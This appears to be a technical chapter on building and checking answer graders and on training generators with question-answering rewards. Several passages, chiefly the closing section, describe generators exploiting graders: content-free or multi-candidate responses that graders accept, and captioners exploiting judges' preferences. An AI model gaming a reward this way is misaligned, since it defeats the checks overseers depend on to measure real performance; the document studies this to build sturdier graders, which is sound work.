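| How NP relates to co-NP | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.83 | No |

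No F1 threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Any threshold that accepts "secondary school" also accepts the wrong claim about P and NP, and the first three answers fail at every threshold above zero.

Whether an answer is acceptable also depends on the question. "Secondary school" is enough only because the question already mentions teachers. It depends, too, on which of the two answers is the reference. Raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" where the reference was just "HIV/AIDS". If the two were swapped, the answer would leave out a cause. F1 is the same in both directions, so Bulian and colleagues replaced it with a one-way rule, under which an answer is acceptable if it keeps all the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous.

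### Building a trained grader

A trained grader learns to grade from examples, each with a question, a reference, an answer and a label. To get realistic wrong answers, Bulian and colleagues split SQuAD's training questions into five parts and trained five QA models, each on four of the parts, then had each model answer the questions in the remaining part. They discarded answers identical to the reference, which need no grader, and kept 9,090 examples for training. The test answers came from three other QA models.

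Human raters labeled each answer by first saying whether it was completely different from the reference. If it wasn't, they said whether it could replace the reference under the one-way rule, and if it couldn't, whether it left something out or added something bad. An earlier version with only one question, whether one answer could be used in place of the other, often confused raters. With the longer wording, two raters of the same example agreed 92% of the time, so a grader that agrees with a single rater about 90% of the time is close to human consistency.

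The proportion of right answers and the kinds of wrong answer both affect what the grader learns. Raters accepted about 70% of the training answers but only about 45% of the test answers, and a grader trained mostly on acceptable answers may lean towards accepting. If most of the wrong answers are off topic, the grader can do well by checking only the topic, and it will not learn to tell "rain" from "infrequent rain". *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a test set for graders, pairs every question with one right and one wrong answer. The same design is useful for training, because learning which questions generators usually get wrong then doesn't help the grader.

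Bulian and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to classify each example. On one QA model's answers, the classifier was right 89.3% of the time when given only the two answers, 90.7% when also given the question, and 89.5% when given the source passage as well. The passage was needed in only 2–3% of cases, and it made the input much longer. On the full test set, the version with the question was right 89.7% of the time, compared with 82.9% for F1 using the best threshold from the training data. A version of the classifier that treated the two answers symmetrically got 84.6%, so the one-way rule accounts for much of the gain over F1.

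After training, the builder freezes the parameters and chooses a threshold for the classifier's probability. Tuning the threshold for accuracy barely helped this classifier (89.8%), but accuracy may be the wrong target for a training reward. Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time, and a grader with a threshold of 0.5 accepts 95% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones. A quarter of the answers it rewards are then wrong. If raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers those acceptance rates to 88% and 2%, the wrong share falls to 8%. The stricter threshold rejects more right answers, but the generator learns to imitate far fewer wrong ones.

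The classifier's main weakness comes from its training data, in which every answer was a span of the passage. A model that writes freely may add a middle name or a more exact date that the passage doesn't support. In a small experiment, the classifier generally accepted such additions.

*TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, introduced another early grader, GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to predict whether people would call an answer truthful. It judged answers without a reference, so it had to learn the facts from its labelled examples. It matched human labels on 90–96% of validation answers, and on 90% of UnifiedQA's answers after training only on answers from GPT models. It matched 89.5% of the labels on answers that people wrote, but 94% of those answers were truthful, so a grader that accepted every answer would have done better.

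Later researchers had to rebuild GPT-judge before using it. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes fine-tuning a new copy through OpenAI's service on the released data. Each group that does this gets a slightly different frozen model, so small differences between published scores may come from the graders. Publishing the trained parameters avoids this by letting every group use the same grader.

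### What a grader inherits from its labeller

In 2025, reinforcement learning on reasoning questions created a new demand for graders. Simple rules can check an answer that is a single number, but Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3% of their mathematics problems and 45.4% of their multi-subject exam questions had such answers. They therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on labels from a much larger model.

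Su and colleagues took 20,000 questions from each of the two collections and trained a generator on them by reinforcement learning. The generator wrote four answers to each question, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether each one matched the reference. They kept all 160,000 tuples of question, reference, answer and verdict, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reproduce the verdicts. They left these questions out of their later experiments. Because the generator was still being trained, its answers varied in quality and included formatting errors, which made them more like the answers a grader is used on in practice than a fixed generator's output would be.

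No person labelled these tuples, so the small grader learned what the large model accepts. The large model's occasional random mistakes do limited harm because the other examples outweigh them, but the grader learns its consistent mistakes. If the large model always accepts answers that drop a qualifier, such as "rain" for "infrequent rain", more data of the same kind will only teach the small grader to accept them more reliably.

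Su and colleagues found that the large model's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's. Taking a majority vote over several of the large model's verdicts barely changed the agreement, which suggests that few of the disagreements were random errors. But both judges are language models and may accept the same wrong answers. A builder who uses model labels should have people check a few hundred of them, including extra examples of the kinds of answer most likely to be mislabeled.

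### Writing a grading prompt

A general language model can grade answers without any such training. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, use a frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way to score answers to SQuAD questions during training. The prompt then has to state the rule that a trained grader would learn from examples. Two published prompts make quite different choices:

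| | Su and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What to judge | The final step, which is all the grader sees | Only the final result of the full response |
| What counts as equivalent | An exact match, in any language | Answers that can be converted into each other, ignoring units, symbols and approximation |
| Unclear or incomplete responses | Reject | No instruction |
| The grader's own knowledge | No instruction | Rely only on the reference |
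| Output | YES or NO, with nothing else | An analysis, then a verdict on the last line |

A literal exact match would reject "0.5–1.4 m" when the reference is "50–140 cm". Ignoring units would accept "5 miles" when the reference is "5 km". A better rule is to convert units before comparing quantities, and to accept a missing unit only if the question specifies one.

Neither prompt covers extra claims. If the reference is "Napoleon" and the response is "Napoleon, who was born in Paris", the answer is right but the birthplace is wrong (he was born in Corsica). A grader that has only the reference can't reliably check this, so it is usually best to ignore claims that the question didn't ask for and to check them separately if they matter. A response that offers alternatives, such as "Napoleon or Tsar Alexander", should fail even though it contains the reference, because it doesn't commit to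 an answer.

When a generator responds "I don't know" to an answerable question, the response should be labeled as a refusal, separate from correct answers and ordinary errors. This distinguishes a cautious generator from one that invents answers. If the text contains no answer, the reference should indicate this so that a refusal matches it.

A prompt that settles these points could read:

```
Decide whether the response answers the question as the reference does.
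Use only the reference to decide what is correct.
Accept different wording and correctly converted units.
Reject a response that leaves out part of what was asked, contradicts
the reference, or offers alternatives that do not all match it.
Ignore other additional claims.
Reply with one word: ACCEPT, REJECT, or NONE if there is no answer.
```

If the grader writes an analysis first, the program that reads its reply should look for the verdict only on the last line, because the analysis may quote the word "yes" from the response. The program should also count replies without a valid verdict. Su and colleagues give these replies a reward of 0, which is safe for training, but scoring them 0 in an evaluation would make a rise in unreadable replies look like a fall in the generator's accuracy.

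A one-word reply is useful because its probability can serve as a graded score. In Su and colleagues' version, a response that the grader accepts with probability 0.7 scores 0.7, and one that it rejects with probability 0.8 scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Similarly, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the points on a 20-point scale, weighted by the probability of each, instead of taking the most probable one. With ordinary single scores, 27% of comparisons between two attempts at a programming task ended in a tie, and the averages broke most of these ties. The grader in that paper has no reference answers, so the result supports using probabilities to compute scores but doesn't show how well a model matches responses to a reference.

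### Measuring agreement

To find out how reliable a grader is, its builder compares its verdicts with people's. Suppose a person and a grader judge the same 1,000 answers (the numbers are invented):

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Person rejects | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

They agree on 920 answers, or 92%. But a grader that accepted everything would agree on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

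κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if the two gave their verdicts independently at their usual rates. Here pₑ is 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.704, so κ is 0.216 / 0.296, or 0.73. Full agreement gives 1, and the grader that accepts everything gets 0.

Kappa still combines two kinds of error. This grader rejects only 20 of the 800 right answers (2.5%) but accepts 60 of the 200 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 30%. Anyone who plans to use the grader as a reward needs to know its false positive rate.

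### Answer matching and multiple choice

Chandak and colleagues use a close relative of kappa, Scott's π, which replaces the two raters' acceptance rates with their average. (In the example above it is also 0.73.) They tested several ways of scoring a 7-billion-parameter generator on hard mathematics questions, for which a rule-based program supplied the correct verdicts. In the method they call answer matching, the generator sees only the question, and a grader compares its answer with the reference:

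| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

The small model graded much better with the reference than a model about 400 times its size did without it. A judge without a reference has to come close to solving the problem, which is usually harder than comparing two answers. In ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors were false positives, where the generator picked the right option for a question it couldn't answer without seeing the options.

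Judging each option separately gave the generator an estimated accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the verdicts on individual questions agreed poorly with the ground truth. As with APES, the average was more reliable than the individual verdicts that a training reward would use.

Answers in ordinary language are harder to compare with a reference than mathematical ones. To test whether models can grade them, two of the researchers graded responses from four models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent large grader models agreed with one researcher about as well as the other researcher did. Models scored over 20 points lower on GPQA-Diamond with free-form answers than with multiple choice, and some changed rank. Free-form evaluation cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when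 they had options to consider.

These results cover ordinary responses. Chandak and colleagues did not test generators that give vague answers, or several answers at once, to get past the grader.

### VerifyBench and its hard set

VerifyBench covers more kinds of answer and many more graders. Yan and colleagues collected questions from 41 sources, had 22 models answer them, and had at least two people judge each answer. The final set has 2,000 answers, half of them wrong, divided equally among numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice answers and text.

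For the hard set, they ran five strong graders on about 1.45 million answers, looked for cases where the graders split three to two, and had people label a sample. Of the 1,000 answers in this set, 709 are wrong. These are the accuracies of some of the graders:

| Grader | VerifyBench | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every answer | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Rule-based program for mathematics | 67.0% | 76.0% |
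| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters, prompted | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, prompted | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 92.4% | 62.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion, trained | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| CompassVerifier, 3 billion, trained | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| Su and colleagues' grader, 7 billion, trained | 94.0% | 72.2% |

On the ordinary set, Su and colleagues' grader slightly outscores the model that labelled its data, so a trained grader doesn't necessarily inherit all of its labeller's errors. But their grader only matches a prompted Qwen3 model of similar size. Training made a larger difference for the smallest graders and for difficult cases. The 0.5-billion-parameter xVerify beat a prompted model more than three times its size on both sets.

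On the hard set, a grader that rejects every answer scores 70.9%, so 72.2% would be a poor result. Even that figure is doubtful, because the grader's scores for the four kinds of answer give an average of about 66.6%. The paper's text also gives 72.4% as the highest score on this set, while its table shows 87.9%. The rule-based program probably does well because it rejects so many answers and most answers in this set are wrong.

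The set is also unfair to the five models that helped select it, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It contains only answers that at least two of the five misjudged, so their average accuracy on it could not be much above 60%. The comparison between Su and colleagues' grader and its labeller is therefore reliable only on the ordinary set.

A grader's accuracy on VerifyBench seems to matter for training. When Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter generator with different graders, the two most accurate graders clearly improved it, while some weak ones made it worse.

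The highest recent agreement figure comes from selected cases. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B grade each answer with three different prompts and kept only the answers that received the same verdict each time. Human verdicts on 100 items matched these labels 98% of the time (kappa 0.96). This is a good way to get clean labels, but a grader that has to score every answer can't skip the disputed ones. If one answer in ten were disputed, and the grader were right about 60% of those and 98% of the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 94%.

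### Rare kinds of answer

A grader can do well on all these measures and still fail on one kind of answer. Suppose 1,000 test answers include 20 that name two candidates, such as "Napoleon or Tsar Alexander", and the grader makes these errors:

| Kind of answer | Number | Grader's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 10 rejected | 2% |
| Wrong, with one candidate | 480 | 5 accepted | 1% |
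| Wrong, with two candidates | 20 | 16 accepted | 80% |

The grader accepts four out of five answers that name two candidates, but this doesn't show in its overall agreement of 96.9%, kappa of 0.94, or false positive rate of 4.2% (21 out of 500). These overall figures hold only while such answers stay rare, and training a generator on this grader would reward it for writing more of them.

Deliberately writing examples of each suspicious kind of response is a more efficient way to find wrong answers that a grader accepts than enlarging an ordinary test set. These kinds include responses that give two candidate answers, restate the question, sound confident without answering, or give the correct number with the wrong unit, as well as empty responses, which some graders accept. Each kind needs a few hundred examples, because with only 20, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate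 anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The false positive rate should be reported separately for each kind, since an average would depend on how many examples of each the test set contains.

### When the reference is at fault

All these tests treat the reference as correct. If 4% of the references are wrong, a perfect generator scores about 96%, and training against the wrong references rewards a generator for repeating their errors. Letting the grader overrule the reference is a poor remedy, because the grader then has to judge answers from its own knowledge. When Yan and colleagues removed the references, grading accuracy on VerifyBench fell from 95.8% to 78.9% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 92.4% to 77.3% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It is safer to have a person check the reference wherever several strong generators agree with one another but not with it.

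A reference can also be correct but incomplete. Bulian and colleagues scored answers against one reference per question and against all the available references, about three on average. With the extra references, one QA model's F1 rose from 86.6 to 94.2, and the score their trained classifier gave it rose from 92.1 to 96.0. A trained grader thus partly makes up for missing references, but adding more still helps.

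Some questions have several right answers. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that had a single right answer and were specific enough to answer without options, which left 493 of the 800 MMLU-Pro questions they had annotated and 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. This removed many questions in law, history and psychology, so their results are weak evidence about grading in those subjects. Su and colleagues made their exam questions by deleting the wrong options from multiple-choice ones. Without those options, some of the questions may have several right answers, in which case a grader trained on the labels would learn to reject good answers.

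Builders who keep questions with several correct answers should list every acceptable answer and record whether a response must give one or all of them. "Name a moon of Mars" needs either Phobos or Deimos, while "Name the moons of Mars" needs both. The prompt should also state that order doesn't matter, since Yan and colleagues found that graders often rejected correct values for being in a different order from the reference.

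Listing every correct answer is impractical when there are too many. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a reference can show only one of countless solutions, and it can be hard even to tell whether two drawings show the same network. A short program can instead check the answer for a loop directly.

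## Training generators of text on question-answering rewards

Training a generator on a question-answering score requires computing the score for every text the generator produces during training, and each training input needs its own questions. Researchers have trained summarizers this way since at least 2018, and more recently have used the method for image captions, highlighted passages, search results and changes to a model's own parameters.

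### From questions to a reward

The questions can come from a human-written text. *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2018) converted human summaries into question-answer pairs and used them to train a model that builds its summary from pieces of the article. *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2019) developed the approach further. This method requires a human summary for every training article, but its questions concern what a person thought worth keeping. Questions written from the source need no human summary, though many will be about minor details. Some datasets, such as SQuAD, already contain questions.

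For a summary, one round of training goes like this:

1. The generator writes several summaries of the same article.
2. The reader receives one summary and one question at a time, without the article, and answers.
3. A program compares the answers with the reference answers and averages the results for each summary.
4. The program adds any terms for fluency and length.
5. The update makes the summaries with above-average rewards more probable.

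The Harbour Bridge report used earlier yields six questions, so scoring four summaries of it takes 24 answers from the reader. Doing the same for 50,000 such articles would take 1.2 million. Asking only two questions about each summary cuts this to 400,000 but makes each reward noisier. If the reader answers in its own words, an answer grader may have to run as well.

A question-answering reward is a poor measure of how well a text reads, since a bare list of names and numbers could answer all the questions. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty or continue some supervised training on human-written texts. They also have to limit length, because an extra sentence may answer another question and seldom makes an answer wrong. Without a limit, the generator could get a top score by copying the whole article.

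### Hidden and visible questions

What the generator learns to write depends heavily on whether it receives the questions. Suppose a training step draws one of the six bridge questions at random. If the question is hidden, a summary that covers three of the six facts earns an average reward of 0.5, and adding a fourth raises this to 0.67. The generator can improve its average only by covering more of the six facts. If the question is visible and is about the cost, "Repairs will cost £4 million" earns the full reward. Further facts don't increase the reward, and they use up space if there is a length limit.

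Over many articles, a generator can still learn what sort of question to expect. If most of the hidden questions ask for names and numbers, its summaries will fill up with them. The reward therefore favours covering what the question writer tends to ask about, which may differ from what matters to people.

Showing the generator the question makes sense when the text will serve only that question, as with search results for a user's query. The main danger is that the generator may write the answer into the text, as Rainier sometimes did. Some of the systems below let the generator only mark or select existing text, which prevents it from inventing an answer, but it can still work out the answer and point to it.

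A reward based on one question also leaves most of a longer text unchecked. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, studied small models that write out their reasoning about a passage before they answer. On questions about news articles, 67% of one model's answers agreed with the article, but every sentence was supported in only 6% of its reasoning texts. The figure was still only 39% when they counted just the steps that mattered for the answer. A reward for the correct answer reinforces the unsupported sentences along with the rest.

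To test whether such errors do harm, Nie and colleagues took cases where faulty reasoning had led to a correct answer and had another model write new questions about the faulty steps. The small model's answers to these questions contradicted the article or lacked support in it 59% of the time. This estimate is high because the researchers kept the most misleading of five candidate questions in each case.

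### An early test on news summaries

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) wrote their questions from the article, two years before QuestEval. The questions are fill-in-the-blank, as in APES, and a BERT model trained on SQuAD answers them. One score is the average token F1 of the answers. The other, called confidence, is the average probability that BERT assigns to the correct answer, even if it ranks another answer higher.

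They compared these scores with human ratings of summaries from three systems. The table shows rank correlations (ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with the human one):

| Score | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| F1, questions from the article | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Confidence, questions from the human summary | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Confidence, questions from the article | 0.33 | 0.31 |

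BERT's confidence may track readability better than F1 does because garbled text lowers that confidence even when BERT's best answer stays the same. But all the correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the rankings.

The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of scores to the human ratings, using the geometric mean of readability and relevance as the target:

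reward = 0.8576 × ROUGE-L + 2.274 × confidence + 0.6413 × F1.

Confidence and F1 use questions from the article, but ROUGE-L still requires a human summary. The weights are also based on little data. The paper gives the number of rated samples as 100 in one place and 50 in another.

For training, they started with a summarizer that had already learned from human summaries. For each article, it wrote one summary by random sampling and another by always taking the most probable next word. If the sampled summary earned the higher reward, the update made it more probable, and otherwise less probable. The full training loss was

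L = γ L_RL + (1 − γ) L_ML,

where L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, L_ML is the ordinary supervised loss on human summaries, and γ sets the balance between them.

Three English speakers rated the results on 50 test articles, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-L | Confidence | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 37.44 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 41.60 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
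| Three scores, equal weights | 38.33 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Three scores, learned weights | 37.94 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Learned weights, plus validation articles | 38.23 | 41.75 | 6.40 | 6.75 |
| Learned weights, plus test articles | 37.96 | 42.14 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human summaries | – | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

Training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE-L scores by more than four points but made the summaries nearly unreadable. They often began sensibly and then became meaningless. Training on the learned reward significantly improved relevance, and the slight drop in readability was not significant.

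These runs may have differed in more than their rewards. The runs with question-answering scores used a γ of 0.5. The paper doesn't state γ for the ROUGE-L run, but describes that run as consistent with earlier work by Paulus and colleagues, who used 0.9984. If Scialom and colleagues also used that value, the supervised loss had a weight of 0.0016, about 300 times smaller than in the other runs. That loss helps keep the text fluent, so its low weight could explain part of the collapse.

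Some evidence still suggests that ROUGE-L itself lowers readability. In Paulus and colleagues' experiments, people found summaries from a model trained with a γ of 0.9984 more readable than those from supervised training alone, so giving the supervised loss such a small weight doesn't always ruin the text. The two runs that combined three scores also used the same γ, but readability was a point lower in the run that weighted the scores equally, which gave ROUGE-L a third of the total weight instead of 23%. A run with ROUGE-L alone and a γ of 0.5 would have settled the question.

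The learned reward also detects unreadable text poorly. Its formula, applied to the average scores, gives 132.9 for the supervised model and 130.6 for the one trained on ROUGE-L. This ranks the two correctly, but the ROUGE-L model scores less than 2% lower even though its readability is 70% lower. The models with equal and learned weights both get 136.4, although their readability differs by a point. The supervised loss may therefore be much of the reason the summaries stayed readable.

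Questions from an article don't require a human summary, so the researchers could also train on articles that had none. One variant trained on the test articles, including those that the raters later saw. It had the highest relevance of all, 6.80, but this score doesn't show how the model would do on new articles. The variant trained on validation articles is a fairer test. Its relevance was almost as high, at 6.75, but its readability was significantly lower than the supervised model's.

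### Image captions

A caption, like a summary, should be useful to people with different questions. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text, to write captions without seeing the questions. The frozen reader is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which sees only the caption, as in CapRL++, the later version that Yang and colleagues extended to video. The reward for a caption c is

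R(c) = (1 / N) Σ r(c, qₖ), where the sum runs over N questions drawn at random from those about the picture.

r is 1 if the reader picks the correct option and 0 otherwise. Training includes a KL penalty but no separate reward for format.

A 72-billion-parameter model wrote the questions. The researchers kept a question only if Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered it correctly with the picture and incorrectly without it, which left about 75,000 pictures. The filter removes questions whose wording reveals the answer, but also every question that a small model can't answer from the picture. The captioner started as that small model, so the reward mainly teaches it to write down details it could already recognize.

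Training with one question per picture worked nearly as well as training with more. In a test with 20,000 pictures, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 40.6% before training to 48.0% with one question per picture and 48.5% with two or three. This is expected if the questions are hidden, because the captioner can't tell which detail will matter and so gains by describing many, and the other pictures supply other kinds of question. The number of answers per caption mattered slightly more. One answer per caption gave 47.3% and four gave 48.4%, probably because a single answer depends too much on the order of the options.

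For the main evaluation, a reader used the captions to answer questions from eleven benchmarks. The average score rose from 39.9% to 48.3%, the same as with captions from the untrained 72-billion-parameter model. Infographics improved most, from 40.2% to 64.8%. The researchers also trained the captioner on direct ratings of its captions from two judging models, used separately. The average score was 42.5% with one judge and 38.4% with the other, as the captioner learned to exploit the judges' preferences.

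The reader in this evaluation was a fine-tuned version of the one used in training, so some of the 8.4-point gain might come from captions that suit this particular reader. In a second test, which avoids this problem, Xing and colleagues trained new image-and-text models on the captions and tested them on questions about pictures the models could see. Replacing the captions in two existing datasets with CapRL's, while keeping the same pictures, raised the average score over twelve benchmarks from 56.7% to 58.7% for one dataset and from 57.1% to 59.9% for the other.

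These new models also used a Qwen language model. When the language model was InternLM2.5-7B, which is from a different family, CapRL's captions beat those of the better existing dataset by 2.2 points, although the pictures differed as well as the captions. CapRL's captions therefore seem better in general, but by less than the main evaluation suggests.

### Highlighted evidence

A model can overlook a fact in a long text that it would have used in a short one. HiLight, a system built by Li and colleagues, is meant to prevent this by adding highlight tags to the text without changing its words. A small model receives the question and the text and gives each token a probability of being highlighted. During training, the program samples tokens according to these probabilities, up to 15% of the text for question-answering tasks, and joins nearby ones into passages. The reader, a frozen Qwen3-14B,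 then receives the question and the full tagged text.

Two of the datasets were SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. For these, the reward is

R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × exact match.

The partial credit from F1 helps because exact match alone would often give every attempt at a question a reward of zero. Two more terms in the loss keep the average highlighting probability near the 15% limit and stop the small model from settling on one pattern too early.

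These are the results on HotpotQA:

| Input to the reader | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text without highlights | 55.6% | 70.6% |
| Random highlights | 52.1% | 63.5% |
| Only the passages that HiLight selected | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| Full text with HiLight's highlights | 60.6% | 74.1% |

Random tags lowered both scores, so adding tags doesn't help by itself. The selected passages weren't sufficient on their own either, perhaps because the reader needs the surrounding text to connect facts from different articles. Methods that search for a better instruction but leave the text unchanged reached at most 59.3% on exact match and 72.3% on F1, so HiLight's advantage over them is under two points.

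The small model had no labels for evidence, but its highlights overlapped with the sentences people had marked as supporting facts (F1 of 0.77). It recovered 72% of the marked text, so it must usually have highlighted more than the answer, even though it could have learned to work out the answer and highlight only that.

Li and colleagues also gave the highlights to readers that had played no part in training. With GPT-5 mini, exact match on HotpotQA rose from 64.6% to 65.7%. They report 1,000 test questions in another analysis of this dataset, and a gain of 1.1 points on a test of that size could easily be due to chance. They tested five other open models on product recommendation instead of question answering. The right product appeared in the top ten 9% to 19% more often, but from a low base. For the training reader, the share rose from 2.3% to 2.9%. The highlights seem to help other readers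 too, but the evidence for question answering is weak.

### Search results

A search system can be trained in much the same way, with the selected documents in place of the generated text. In *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model receives a question and the results of an ordinary search for it. It can then write further search queries, select up to three documents per round, and decide when to stop. A frozen Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answers the question from the selected documents. The reward is called Gain Beyond RAG, where RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of giving a model search results to answer from:

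GBR(Q) = Acc(Q, D) − Acc(Q, D₀).

D is the set of documents the trained model selected for question Q, and D₀ is the top three results of the ordinary search. Acc is 1 if the reader's answer contains the reference answer, or if a language model grader finds the reference in it, and 0 otherwise. During training, the same frozen model serves as reader and grader.

This reward measures uplift, but in practice its second term is always zero, because Jiang and colleagues trained only on questions that the reader got wrong with the ordinary results. This filter removed more than half of the 169,615 available questions and saved time on easy ones. It also prevents the reward from being negative, so training does not penalize the model for losing an answer that an ordinary search would have found. Starting each search with the ordinary results reduces that risk, though the model may still discard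 a document the reader needs.

The comparison system, Search-R1, learned to search and answer with a single model, using exact match as its reward and 170,000 training questions. *s3* used about 2,400. For a fair comparison of the searching, the researchers gave the documents that each system found to the same frozen readers. A different model, Claude 3 Haiku, graded the answers. These are average accuracies over six datasets:

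| Frozen reader | Ordinary search | Search-R1's documents | s3's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.5% | 54.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (used in training) | 50.6% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.1% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

The gain over ordinary search was 7.0 points with the reader used in training and slightly larger with the other two, so it doesn't depend on that reader. This is stronger evidence of transfer than CapRL or HiLight offers. But the lead over Search-R1 was only one to two points, and on MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions, all three readers answered better with Search-R1's documents.

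The choice of grader mattered more than the choice of reader. With Claude 3 Haiku as the reader, exact match was 10.4% for ordinary search and 10.2% for *s3*, so it would have shown no gain. A reader that replies in full sentences rarely matches a short reference exactly. The grading method that *s3* uses agreed with human judgment on 96.4% of samples, while exact match agreed on 15.8%. Training with exact match as the reward gave a final accuracy of 50.5%, slightly below ordinary search.

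Running the reader and grader slowed each *s3* training step to 5.7 minutes, compared with 1.8 minutes for Search-R1. But *s3* needed only about 20 steps, so training took under two hours, compared with 63 hours for Search-R1.

### Changes to a model's own parameters

In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang and colleagues reward a model for how well it absorbs a passage into its parameters. The model reads a passage from SQuAD and lists up to ten of its 28 layers. A fixed procedure then trains small add-on weights in those layers on statements that another model derived from the passage. The changed model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The questions play no part in the choice of layers, so they are hidden in the sense used above.

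The frozen model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is an answer grader in this design, since the model that answers is the one that changes. The reward for an update after passage t is

r = Accₜ − (λ / (t − 1)) Σ (bₛ − Accₛ), where the sum runs over the earlier passages s = 1 … t − 1.

Accₜ is the accuracy on the new passage, Accₛ is the current accuracy on an earlier passage, and bₛ is the accuracy on that earlier passage just after the model learned it. The sum measures forgetting, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, sets the weight of forgetting in the score. Suppose one choice of layers gives 0.45 on the new passage but lowers accuracy on earlier passages by an average of 0.15, while another gives 0.38 and lowers it by 0.02. The second choice scores higher, at 0.36 against 0.30.

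This reward takes a lot of compute because the model must be updated before it can be scored. Each round involves 500 small training runs, one for each of ten choices of layers on each of 50 passages. Under the formula, every candidate must also answer the questions on all earlier passages again, which brings the total to 12,750 sets of questions per round.

They tested the method on a stream of 100 new passages:

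| Method | Accuracy just after each passage | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL, an earlier method of self-training | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| Learned choice, λ = 0 | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Learned choice, λ = 1 | 35.4% | 20.5% |

The penalty for forgetting clearly helped, and the learned choice of layers was much better than a fixed one at absorbing a new passage. But after 100 passages, the best trained model scored below 28.2% on the passages it had absorbed earlier, and the original model had scored 28.2% without reading anything. The grader is also a frozen copy of the model that training started from, so it would be worth repeating the measurement with a grader from another family.

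The formula may explain some of the forgetting, because it averages the losses over all earlier passages. When λ is 1, all the earlier passages together have the same weight as the one new passage. At the fiftieth passage, an update that gains ten points on the new passage and loses five on each of the 49 earlier ones still raises the reward by 0.05, even though the model answers far fewer questions correctly overall. Increasing λ with the number of passages would correct this. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar change for long texts, making λ depend on the length of the context.

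## How generators exploit the evaluator, and what repairs it

An evaluator can be accurate overall and still misjudge rare responses, such as the answers that named two candidates. Training can make such responses common, because each update makes whatever the evaluator accepts more probable. A response that the generator initially gave one time in ten thousand can become its reply to nearly every question.

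Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers, 5% of ordinary wrong ones and 67% of content-free responses, such as bare punctuation or a stock phrase that announces a solution without giving one. A generator that is right 40% of the time earns an average reward of 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.41 by answering and 0.67 by giving content-free responses. If its accuracy is p, answering earns 0.05 + 0.90p, which is more than 0.67 only when p is above about 69%. Before training, the grader's verdicts are 95% accurate. Once the generator has switched to content-free responses, every response is wrong and the grader accepts 67% of them, so the grader's accuracy falls to 33% even though its parameters have not changed.

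*Verifier Errors in RLVR* states the problem as a sum ("verifier" is another word for such an evaluator). If *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) is right to assume a grader that accepts every correct response, then

P(accepted) = P(correct) + P(accepted error).

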